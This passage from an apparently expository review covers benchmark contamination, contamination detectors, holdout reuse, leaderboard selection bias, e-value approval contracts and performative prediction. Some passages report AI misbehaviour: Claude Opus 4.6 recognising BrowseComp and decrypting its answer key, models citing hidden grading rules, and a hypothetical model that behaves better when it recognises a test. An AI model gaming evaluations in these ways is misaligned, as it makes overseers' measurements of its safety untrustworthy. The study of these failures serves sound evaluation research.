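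In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (September 2026) studied how often leaks change the ranking of models. They used recorded answers from 47 public models and from 74 models fine-tuned with known amounts of contamination. For each question, they compared accuracy on the original wording and on a paraphrase, since a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original. Paraphrasing can also make questions harder, and on one benchmark clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so they subtracted the same difference for a clean model.

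In the standard contaminated condition, training on the test set raised accuracy on the original wording by 18.7 points relative to the paraphrases. Training only on the benchmark's training questions had no detectable effect. Among the 47 public models, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only three of 188 model-benchmark pairs showed an unusual advantage on the original questions over both paraphrases and newly written ones. The largest of these was 16.4 points relative to paraphrases, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

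These results support rankings but provide little evidence for guarantees. A buyer who needs an error rate below 30% learns almost nothing from an accurate ranking. Xiao and Cheng compare the public models with one another, so their method cannot detect inflation that all the models share. Their evidence that scores rise comes from the deliberately contaminated models. The public models also date from the era of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5.

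### What should a corrected score subtract?

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues found that newer models varied widely in how much of a test they leaked. They gave each of four base models, which have not yet had assistant training, a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a spelling mistake in one of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

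The researchers then calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Over 20 benchmarks, this reduced ERNIE's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models. But the score assumes that the model could not have solved any leaked item without the leak. In the earlier example, the Anti-Hack score would be 56%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected 76%.

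The published figures also make it possible to calculate what happens if the leaked items are deleted instead.

| Benchmark | Leaked to ERNIE | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100%, on 6 items |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97%, on 73 items |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86%, on about 260 items |
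| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50%, on 293 items |

Deleting the leaked items lowers ERNIE's average across all 20 benchmarks only to about 84, and ERNIE still ranks first. It therefore falls to last place only when leaked items receive no credit. But deletion can leave very little evidence. ERNIE solved all six remaining HumanEval problems, but six successes show with 95% confidence only that its accuracy on such problems is above 61%.

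Deleting leaked items probably still leaves ERNIE's score too high, because a model can have learned an item even if it doesn't reproduce it in full. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but can have different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 99% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6% counted as leaked under the strict rule. Qin and colleagues also warn that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data were clean. On GPQA-Main, deletion removes ERNIE's lead, since the other three models score between 48% and 51%. It remains unclear whether ERNIE would lead on fresh questions.

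Grading rules can leak too. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, Kimi-K3.1-Pro cited what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests on nine of 63 tasks, while the earlier Kimi-K3 did so on one. When separately asked to list its instructions for a musical harmony task, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, although the task mentioned none of them. Standard vocal ranges appear in textbooks, so this is weaker evidence of a leak than a reproduced spelling mistake.

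### When the model finds the answer key during the test

Clean training data don't prevent a model from finding the answers while it takes the test. BrowseComp measures how well AI agents find obscure information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key in two of 1,266 tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that, after hundreds of failed searches, the model inferred from the question's extreme specificity that it might come from a test. It worked through a list of known benchmarks until it identified BrowseComp, then found the encryption method and the key in public code. Its web tool couldn't read the encrypted file, so the model found another copy and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

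In one case the model confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly. It tried the same strategy in 16 more tasks but ran into technical obstacles. Anthropic doesn't regard this as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted the model's searches. One successful attempt exposed every answer, which is worrying for a statistical guarantee. If the agents working on different tasks had shared their files, a single decryption could have contaminated the whole test.

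Correcting for unintended solutions changed the scores very little. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, an improved detector flagged 11 such solutions in the multi-agent version of the test. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those tasks, and the model still solved eight of them. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by 0.87 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that the same kind of review lowered a score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Both corrections are much smaller than the 3.8-point Hoeffding margin for a test of this size.

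Rerunning the tasks is better than deleting them or marking them wrong, because it measures what the model can do without the leak. But this is possible only when the answers are outside the model, such as on a website the evaluator can block. An evaluator can't easily remove what a model learned in training.

### Proving contamination by shuffling the test

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, but they can sometimes prove contamination from the model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) does this with exchangeability. If a benchmark's creators shuffled its items before publication, every order was equally likely. A model that never saw the file would assign the published order a higher probability than another order only by chance, but a model trained on the file may do so because it learned which question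 follows which, as ERNIE had.

The basic test has four steps.

1. Join the items in their published order and compute the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items m times and compute the probability of each shuffled version.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, and call this number k. The p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).
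4. Report contamination if the p-value is at most α.

If the model is independent of the benchmark, the published order is one more random order. Its rank among the m + 1 versions is equally likely to be any number from 1 to m + 1, so with 99 shuffles it comes first by chance only one time in 100. The same argument gives conformal prediction its coverage, and it requires no assumption about how the model works. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α for every clean model.

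The basic test needs a huge number of shuffles to produce a very small p-value, so Oren and colleagues also divide the benchmark into blocks. Within each block, they compare the model's log-probability for the published order with its average over shuffled orders, then combine the differences in a t-test. This version is far more sensitive, but its limit on false alarms is only approximate and assumes independent items.

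To see what the block test could detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on text that included ten test sets, each appearing between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion, and missed all three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. They also applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks, and found little evidence of contamination. Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001 on one science benchmark, but they consider this borderline because they ran so many tests.

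The guarantee also requires the benchmark's original order to be random. MMLU, a collection of 57 tests in different subjects, did not meet this requirement. On 14 of its files, the contamination test gave a false positive for at least one of two models that could not have seen them. Oren and colleagues excluded those files and urged creators to shuffle their benchmarks and say so.

### Why passing the test does not prove that a model is clean

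The test limits the rate of false alarms on clean models but not the rate of missed contamination. If a developer shuffles the items before training on them, the published order is one random order among many, so the test flags the contaminated model no more often than a clean one. It can also miss a model that trained on paraphrased items or learned from the same sources the benchmark's authors used. Oren and colleagues point out that somebody could hide an encrypted copy of the benchmark in the model's parameters, where it would be nearly impossible to find.

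Suppose half of all models are contaminated, and the contamination test flags 30% of these and 5% of clean ones. A flagged model has an 86% chance of being contaminated, but a model that passes has only a 58% chance of being clean, up from 50% before the test. Even a correct flag doesn't show which items leaked or how much they raised the score, so an evaluator can't use it to correct the result.

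Other detectors try to identify individual leaked items, which is necessary for deleting them. Wang and colleagues found that these detectors are fragile on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data and half the questions from each of six benchmarks, then tested how well ten detectors could distinguish that half from the other. The best detector had an average AUROC of 0.89, and a simpler one, based on the probability the model assigns to its own responses, had 0.75.

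The researchers then continued training the model on clean questions only, using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After 156 steps, the simpler detector's AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing. The model had retained the leaked questions, since after a shorter run of the same training it still scored 7.1 points higher than a model with clean fine-tuning. The detector failed mainly because of clipping, a common technique that stops an example from influencing training once the model's behaviour on it has changed too much. In a shorter run, the AUROC was 0.61 with clipping and 0.73 without it. A developer could therefore unintentionally hide a leak through routine training.

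Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which could already reason well, on half the questions and their worked solutions. Its average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, but no detector had an average AUROC above 0.63. The model's confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of the questions as on the half it had trained on.

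In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) use changes in accuracy to look for signs that a model has already seen a benchmark. Several instances of the model delete parts of a question, rewrite it and add noise, and another instance answers from the combined result. These answers should not be systematically better than answers based on a faithful copy of the question, but for several models they were. Song and colleagues interpret the gains as a sign that fragments of the question had reactivated memories of the benchmark. However, they used only 100 questions, and several damaged versions may together preserve information that one attempt at a faithful copy loses.

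The added confidence on unseen questions also means that some of the 11.7-point gain may be real. Training on half a benchmark can teach skills that help with the other half, and this part of the gain would carry over to fresh questions of the same kind. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, training on the exact test items raised accuracy on unseen items from 51.2% to 65.6%, while clean training raised it to 59.0%. Researchers who plant a leak can separate memory from skill this way because they know which items the model has seen. An outside evaluator generally doesn't know this and needs questions that could not have been in the training data.

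## What happens when developers tune to the reported scores?

Even a test that stays secret loses value if developers see the scores. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and runs them all on the same 1,000 secret items. The standard error of each score is 1.45 points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the highest score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the versions make similar mistakes, falling to 2.6 points if the scores have a correlation of 0.5. If some versions really are better, part of the winner's lead is real, about half when true accuracies vary as much as the noise does.

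Selection also weakens upper bounds on the rate of rare failures. A version that fails 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests 20 such versions on separate prompts, the chance that at least one does so is 64%, and the developer can then release that version and report no failures.

### Correcting for a list fixed in advance

If the developer chooses all the candidates before seeing any scores, the repair is simple. The chance that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound. For k fixed models and n items, Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that any score is off by more than ε to

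2k exp(−2ε²n).

With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for 100 and 9.4 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of models, k, affects it only through the logarithm of k. In the safety test above, with 3,000 clean trials, allowing for 20 versions doubles the upper limit from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The developer could instead use 500 items to choose a model and the other 500 to score it. The margin would be 6.1 points, about the same as the margin the union bound gives for 100 models. However, this works only once.

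### When later models depend on earlier scores

In practice, developers look at the scores before building the next model. The union bound can then fail badly, as an attack described in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows. The attacker submits random answers to a yes/no test many times, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. With 1,000 items and 1,000 random submissions, the final answers would score about 71% on the test but no better than 50% on fresh questions. That gap of about 21 points is nearly three times the 7.3-point margin that the union bound gives for 1,001 models fixed in advance.

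Only the last submission depended on the scores, but the scores determined which of the 1,000 random submissions went into the vote, and there were 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. A union bound covering all of them would need a margin of 59 points.

Reusing a test set can inflate scores even when the analyst is honest. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features unrelated to the labels. The analyst kept features that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

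### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm, Thresholdout, for answering many such questions from one hidden test set, which they call the holdout set.

1. The developer receives a training set, and the evaluator keeps a holdout set from the same source.
2. The developer asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the evaluator computes it on both sets.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, the evaluator reports the training average. The developer learns only that the holdout set roughly agrees.
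4. If they differ by more, the evaluator reports the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one holdout item hardly changes the probability of any answer. Anything the developer builds from the answers is equally insensitive to single items. A model built this way can't fit the holdout items closely, so its holdout score stays close to its true accuracy. In the simulation, with a threshold of four points, the reported accuracy was at most about four points off.

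The theorem allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants are very large. For 100 questions, a margin of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the proof requires about 5.5 million holdout items. A hundred separate tests of 1,660 items each would give the same assurance with 166,000. Dwork and colleagues used much less cautious settings in their simulation than the proof requires. A model that has memorised the training set would also use up the budget quickly, because its training and holdout averages would differ widely.

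The number of adaptive questions a test can support depends mainly on what the answers reveal. The table combines results for a fixed margin of error from *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) and *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018).

| Questions and answers | Number that n items can support | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact scores | Exponential in n | The union bound applies |
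| Adaptive, exact scores | About n | About n exact averages are enough to reconstruct nearly all the hidden data |
| Adaptive, noisy scores | About n² | Noise hides the individual items |
| Adaptive, pass or fail only | Exponential in n, until a few pass | A long run of failures reveals very little |

Some methods can give numerical answers to far more than n² adaptive questions, but they need impractical amounts of computation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can answer many more than n².

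### Revealing less

A pass/fail rule works well because, until a model passes, the developer gets the same answer, "fail", whatever the hidden test set contains. The models up to the first pass are therefore the ones the developer would have produced by assuming that every model fails. That sequence is fixed in advance, so the union bound applies. With 1,000 items, an evaluator can give pass/fail answers on up to 100 models, each designed using the earlier failures, and the margin for the first that passes is still 6.4 points.

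Competitions need a public ranking, so they have to release more. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is two points, the best score can improve at most 50 times, however many models people submit. This keeps the number of possible histories small enough to apply a union bound over all of them. For k submissions, the worst error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas the attack on ordinary scores produces an error of order √(k/n). When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the method to 1,785 submissions from a machine learning competition on Kaggle, the ranking hardly changed.

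The method assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls.

It also assumes a single ranking, while AI evaluations usually report several scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that if users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of items needed can rise from order log k to order √k with only about log k criteria. They also attacked four language model benchmarks by submitting systems that sent each question at random to one of two existing models, then combining the promising systems into a final one by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed each system's task scores unless an earlier system had matched or beaten it on every task, the final system falsely ranked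 first in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score, the average was 49%. The final system never ranked first on held-out items. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

### What reuse did in practice

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less damage than the theory allows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new images, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over (recounted in Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*). This suggests that tuning to the old tests was not the main cause of the drop. An error rate certified on the old images would still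 have been too optimistic for the new ones. Another 2019 study compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar mistakes, which leaves less noise to exploit. Another is that researchers mostly follow up clear improvements, and so behave roughly as if they were using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues proposed that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, and tested this with AI research agents based on Claude on eight datasets. One agent developed models using validation scores. A fresh agent without access to those scores then received a description of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). It matched the first agent's result, within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of 41 points where the first had improved.

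Telling the agent only whether each model beat the previous best worked as well as giving it the scores, and made a guarantee possible. With 5,000 items and up to 50 models and seven improvements, the 95% margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in 38 of 102 comparisons. The reassuring results therefore depend on what developers can see and how aggressively they optimise the score.

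Commercial leaderboards give developers strong reasons to tune for higher scores. On Chatbot Arena, users compare anonymous answers from two models, and the site turns their votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which results to publish. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To show the effect of chance, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between.

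LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. The difference was indeed within the noise, but a developer who publishes only the best result benefits from that noise. The ratings had margins of error of about 21 points. If 27 equally good variants received independent ratings with such margins, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between the two copies.

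Real variants of one model are not independent. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) estimates that 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants there were, and so can't choose the right correction. Many rankings are too uncertain for the correction to matter. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, even without a correction, only three of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it passed a significance test.

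Arena (2026), as the site is now called, requires developers who publish a score before release to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If it differs, the site removes the score until it can test the released model. This prevents a developer from substituting another model, but it doesn't by itself correct for how many variants the developer tried.

Tuning can also improve performance across the whole population of prompts a test draws from without improving it much elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a benchmark of similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Testing on fresh Arena prompts would confirm this gain, which is real for such prompts, but couldn't show how little of it carries over to other uses.

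### Developers with something to gain

The corrections so far take the submitted models as given, but the approval rule also influences what developers submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) study this in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, using a regulator (the principal) and a drug company (the agent) that knows whether its drug works. A trial costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones.

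Suppose a drug trial costs $10 million and 5% of ineffective drugs pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to receive only $5 million from a trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects a profit of $40 million, so it runs the trial. Suppose also that there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and that 80% of effective drugs pass. If all the companies run trials, one ineffective drug is approved for every 0.8 effective ones, so 56% of approved drugs don't work, even though the test's error rate hasn't changed.

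To make bad products unprofitable, the chance of false approval must be no higher than the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval. For the $1 billion drug, the limit is 1%. AI evaluations often cost little compared with the value of the market they open. If a test costs $1 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the limit is 0.1%, so a false approval rate of 5% is 50 times too high.

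Bates and colleagues applied this calculation to simplified versions of US drug regulation, with trial costs of $50 million. Requiring two successful trials gives an ineffective drug a 0.0625% chance of approval, so testing one loses money on average even if approval is worth $10 billion. If approval is worth $100 billion, the expected profit is $13 million. Under a looser rule that approves 4.94% of ineffective drugs, the expected profit is $444 million even at $10 billion. Real regulatory decisions involve more judgment than these formulas. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, developed a related model of how the approval threshold affects who applies, and checked it against public data on drug approvals.

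### Payoffs built from e-values

A regulator can also make the reward depend on the strength of the evidence, measured by an e-value. The null hypothesis here is that the product doesn't meet the requirement. An e-value is a nonnegative number computed from the test results, and its expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, with no expected profit if that hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence that the product meets the requirement. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 5% if the null hypothesis is true.

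Suppose an AI model must fail less than 1% of the time. An evaluator keeps a running total that starts at one. Each independent trial multiplies the total by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, if the model passes and by 0.1 if it fails. These factors compare a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 1%. The expected factor is exactly one if the true failure rate is 1% and below one if the rate is higher, so the total is an e-value. After 500 trials, it is about 92 if the model never fails and about 9 if it fails once.

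Under the contract that Bates and colleagues propose, the developer pays the cost of the test, C, and receives a licence to earn up to C times the e-value. If the test costs $1 million, 500 trials without a failure allow earnings of up to $92 million. A developer whose model fails 1% of the time has a 0.7% chance of such a run and, on average, can earn no more than the test costs. If the model fails 0.1% of the time, the licence is worth $59 million on average.

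Bates and colleagues prove that a contract makes bad products unprofitable if and only if every reward on offer, divided by C, is an e-value. Such contracts also give the regulator the best worst-case result when it doesn't know how many applicants have bad products. The regulator can let developers choose among e-values, as long as they choose before seeing the data. Risk-averse developers with bad products still stay out, but some with good products may stay out too. The proof doesn't cover a company that likes risk, such as a failing start-up with little left to lose.

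The contract also removes the reward for repeated attempts, as long as the developer pays for each attempt and uses fresh items each time. A hundred attempts with a bad model cost 100C and have an expected return of at most 100C. If the developer can pay once, run k tests and report only the best, the expected value of the largest e-value can be as high as k. Dividing the largest e-value by k gives a valid e-value again. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the contracts to experiments that change as results arrive, and related methods allow continuous monitoring after release.

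### If the model recognises the test

None of these methods detects a model that behaves better in tests. Suppose a developer has 100 versions that all fail 5% of the time in deployment, but five of them recognise tests and fail only 0.1% of the time during testing. If the developer picks the version with the fewest failures in 500 test trials, it will almost always be one of those five. Fresh prompts and a union bound don't help, because that version does fail less often in tests.

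The contract then rewards a version that doesn't meet the requirement of less than 1% failures in deployment. Its expected e-value is 59, the same as for a model that is safe everywhere. The developer profits whether or not it knows why the version scored so well, and if it does know, it has no incentive under the contract to disclose the reason.

An evaluator who has a bound on the Evaluation Differential can include that bound in the null hypothesis. Suppose the requirement is a deployment failure rate below 5%, and the deployment rate exceeds the test rate by at most four percentage points. Any model that breaks the requirement must then fail at least 1% of tests, so the e-value above remains valid. If the difference could be five points, a model could break the requirement and still pass every test. That model would be certain to produce a clean run, so the e-value of a clean run could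 not exceed one, however many trials it included.

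## Can a guarantee hold when deployment changes the data?

Developers can react to a test before they release a model. After the release, the people it affects react as well. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence the outcome they predict. A threshold the bank calibrated on its old records can then fail, even if those records were a fair sample of borrowers at the time.

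The problem is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast invalidates itself, because people act on it. In their overview of the field, *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A graph of the outcome against the forecast must then meet the line where the two are equal, and the forecast at that point comes true even after publication.

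### Distribution maps and stable points

Perdomo and colleagues describe the reaction with a distribution map D, where D(f) is the distribution of the data that results from deploying model f. Suppose a bank sets its interest rate using one predicted default rate θ for all its borrowers, and the true default rate is then 10% + 0.5θ. Before the bank used predictions, the default rate was 10%. If the bank predicts 10%, the rate rises to 15%. If it retrains and predicts 15%, the rate rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions approach 20%, where the true rate equals the prediction because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. A prediction of 20% is performatively stable, which means that retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

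The strength of the reaction is called the sensitivity, L. It limits how far the data can move when the predictor changes from f to g:

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × d(f, g),

where d is the distance between the two predictors. In the example L is 0.5, because the default rate moves by half as much as the prediction. Each round of retraining halves the distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues use a different distance between distributions, but prove a similar result for many kinds of model. Retraining converges if Lβ/γ is below 1, where β measures how strongly the slope of the training loss depends on the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Without such conditions there may be no stable point at all. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 1 when the forecast is below one half and always 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

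A stable model is not always the most accurate one. In another example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, people belong to one of two groups, and the chance of a "yes" is 50% plus or minus μ + εθ, where θ is how far the prediction departs from 50%. The model is stable at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but its error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, these values are 0.22 and 0.25. The larger value overstates the difference between the groups, but it also makes their behaviour more extreme and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A system can therefore meet an error limit partly by changing the people it makes predictions about.

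### Calibrating close to a stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask whether conformal prediction can guarantee coverage at the stable point, where repeated retraining ends. They illustrate L with a lender that approves every applicant whose credit score is above a cut-off. Suppose that receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of default by 20 percentage points, and that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Moving the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.5 changes the decision for 10% of applicants, so the data move by a total variation distance of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Dividing this by the 0.1 change in the cut-off gives an L of 0.2. If scores were five times as dense near the cut-off, L would be 1.

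Their main tool is a transfer theorem. Let f* be a stable predictor, and let f be the predictor that the bank has reached so far, at a distance of at most e from f*. The bank deploys f, waits for people to react, collects a fresh calibration set and computes the usual conformal threshold. For cases from the stable distribution D(f*), the resulting prediction sets have coverage of at least

1 − α − L·e.

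The proof has three steps.

1. The bank fixed f before it collected the calibration set, so the usual guarantee of 1 − α holds for a future case from D(f).
2. By the earlier bound for independent cases, coverage for a future case from D(f*) is lower by at most the total variation distance between D(f) and D(f*).
3. By the definition of sensitivity, that distance is at most L·e.

In the example with one default rate, three rounds of retraining raise the prediction from 10% to 18.75%, which is 1.25 points below the stable 20%. Coverage falls by at most 0.5 × 0.0125, or about 0.6 percentage points, so with a 90% target, coverage is still guaranteed to be at least about 89.4%.

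The first step doesn't involve L, so if the bank stops retraining and keeps f, later borrowers also come from D(f) and the full 90% guarantee holds however strongly people react. The loss of L·e applies only if the data move on to the stable distribution while the bank keeps its old prediction sets. The same argument also bounds the loss from a more common mistake, calibrating before a change and deploying after it. If the calibration set dates from an earlier predictor g, coverage under the new predictor f is at least 1 − α − L·d(f, g). The bank's oldest records correspond to a prediction of zero, so calibrating on them and then predicting 10% can lower coverage by up to five percentage points.

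### The barrier at L = 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee useful prediction sets at the stable point. For any such procedure, there is an environment with a stable predictor in which either coverage falls short or the sets always contain every possible answer.

The proof compares two environments in which someone forecasts the probability θ of an event. The event happens with probability θ + η in the first environment and θ − η in the second, with both probabilities kept between η and 1 − η. Retraining raises the forecast step by step to 1 − η in the first and lowers it to η in the second. At the stable point, the only informative 90% prediction set is therefore "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. But each case contains very little evidence about which environment it comes from, and if η is of order 1/n, no method can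 reliably tell the two apart from n cases.

The theorem rules out guarantees about where the feedback will end, but it doesn't prevent anyone from calibrating the system now in use. With 1,000 cases and η = 0.0005, a forecast of 5% leads to a true rate of 5.05% or 4.95%, so the set "no" has about 95% coverage in both environments. Even if retraining pushes the forecast upwards every time, coverage stays above 90% for about 100 rounds, and the stable point is about 1,900 rounds away.

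The result also seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), which proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data. But in the two environments above, accuracy is easy because the outcome follows the forecast, so almost any forecast nearly comes true. Mahrous and Di Pietro add that accurate probabilities need not produce informative sets. If an event has a 50% chance, a forecast of 50% is perfect, but a 90% prediction set must still contain both outcomes. Perdomo also finds that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable.

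### The data cost below L = 1

When L is below 1, coverage at the stable point is possible but needs more data. Suppose the probability of an event is a + Lθ in one environment and a + δ + Lθ in another. For any given forecast the two differ by δ, but their stable points are a/(1 − L) and (a + δ)/(1 − L), which differ by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a difference of one percentage point becomes ten. To fix the stable point to a given precision, the bank must therefore measure the reaction 1/(1 − L) times as precisely. Since the sample size grows with the square of the precision, the data cost is of order

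1/(1 − L)².

This is 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method with informative prediction sets can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. They give a retraining procedure for smooth, strongly curved losses that comes close to this limit. Their more general procedure multiplies the usual amount by a factor of order 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 at L = 0.9.

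Time may be a greater obstacle than data. The general procedure needs about log n / log(1/L) rounds of retraining. With 10,000 cases, that is 14 rounds at L = 0.5 and 88 at L = 0.9. Each round is a real deployment, and the bank has to wait for people to react before it collects data. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that borrowers may take years to adapt to a new lending model, while drivers adapt to a new navigation system within hours.

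### What the simulations found

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their retraining procedure on *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of borrowers, to which they added simulated manipulation by applicants. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on data from before the manipulation, fell well below its 90% target. The retraining procedure kept coverage close to 90%, but its prediction intervals were considerably wider. The comparison gave the retraining procedure an advantage, because the ordinary method had to use the old data. Testing a third method that calibrated on fresh data without retraining would have shown how much of the improvement came from fresh data alone.

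In a synthetic model, they measured how many cases were needed to bring the coverage shortfall under two percentage points, with L between 0 and 0.7. The results fit the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97 fairly well, which gives 204 cases at L = 0, 525 at L = 0.5 and about 1,290 at L = 0.7. The theory predicts the growth well but overstates the multiplier at moderate values of L. The number of cases grows by factors of 2.6 and 6.3, rather than the theoretical 4 and 11, because the constant 97 doesn't depend on L.

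In a simulation of the two hard environments at L = 1, every run with 5,000 or more cases failed, nearly always because the prediction set contained every answer and otherwise because it had too little coverage. Mahrous and Di Pietro rightly describe the experiments near the barrier as illustrations, since a simulation of one procedure can't show that every procedure fails.

### Does L = 1 mean anything by itself?

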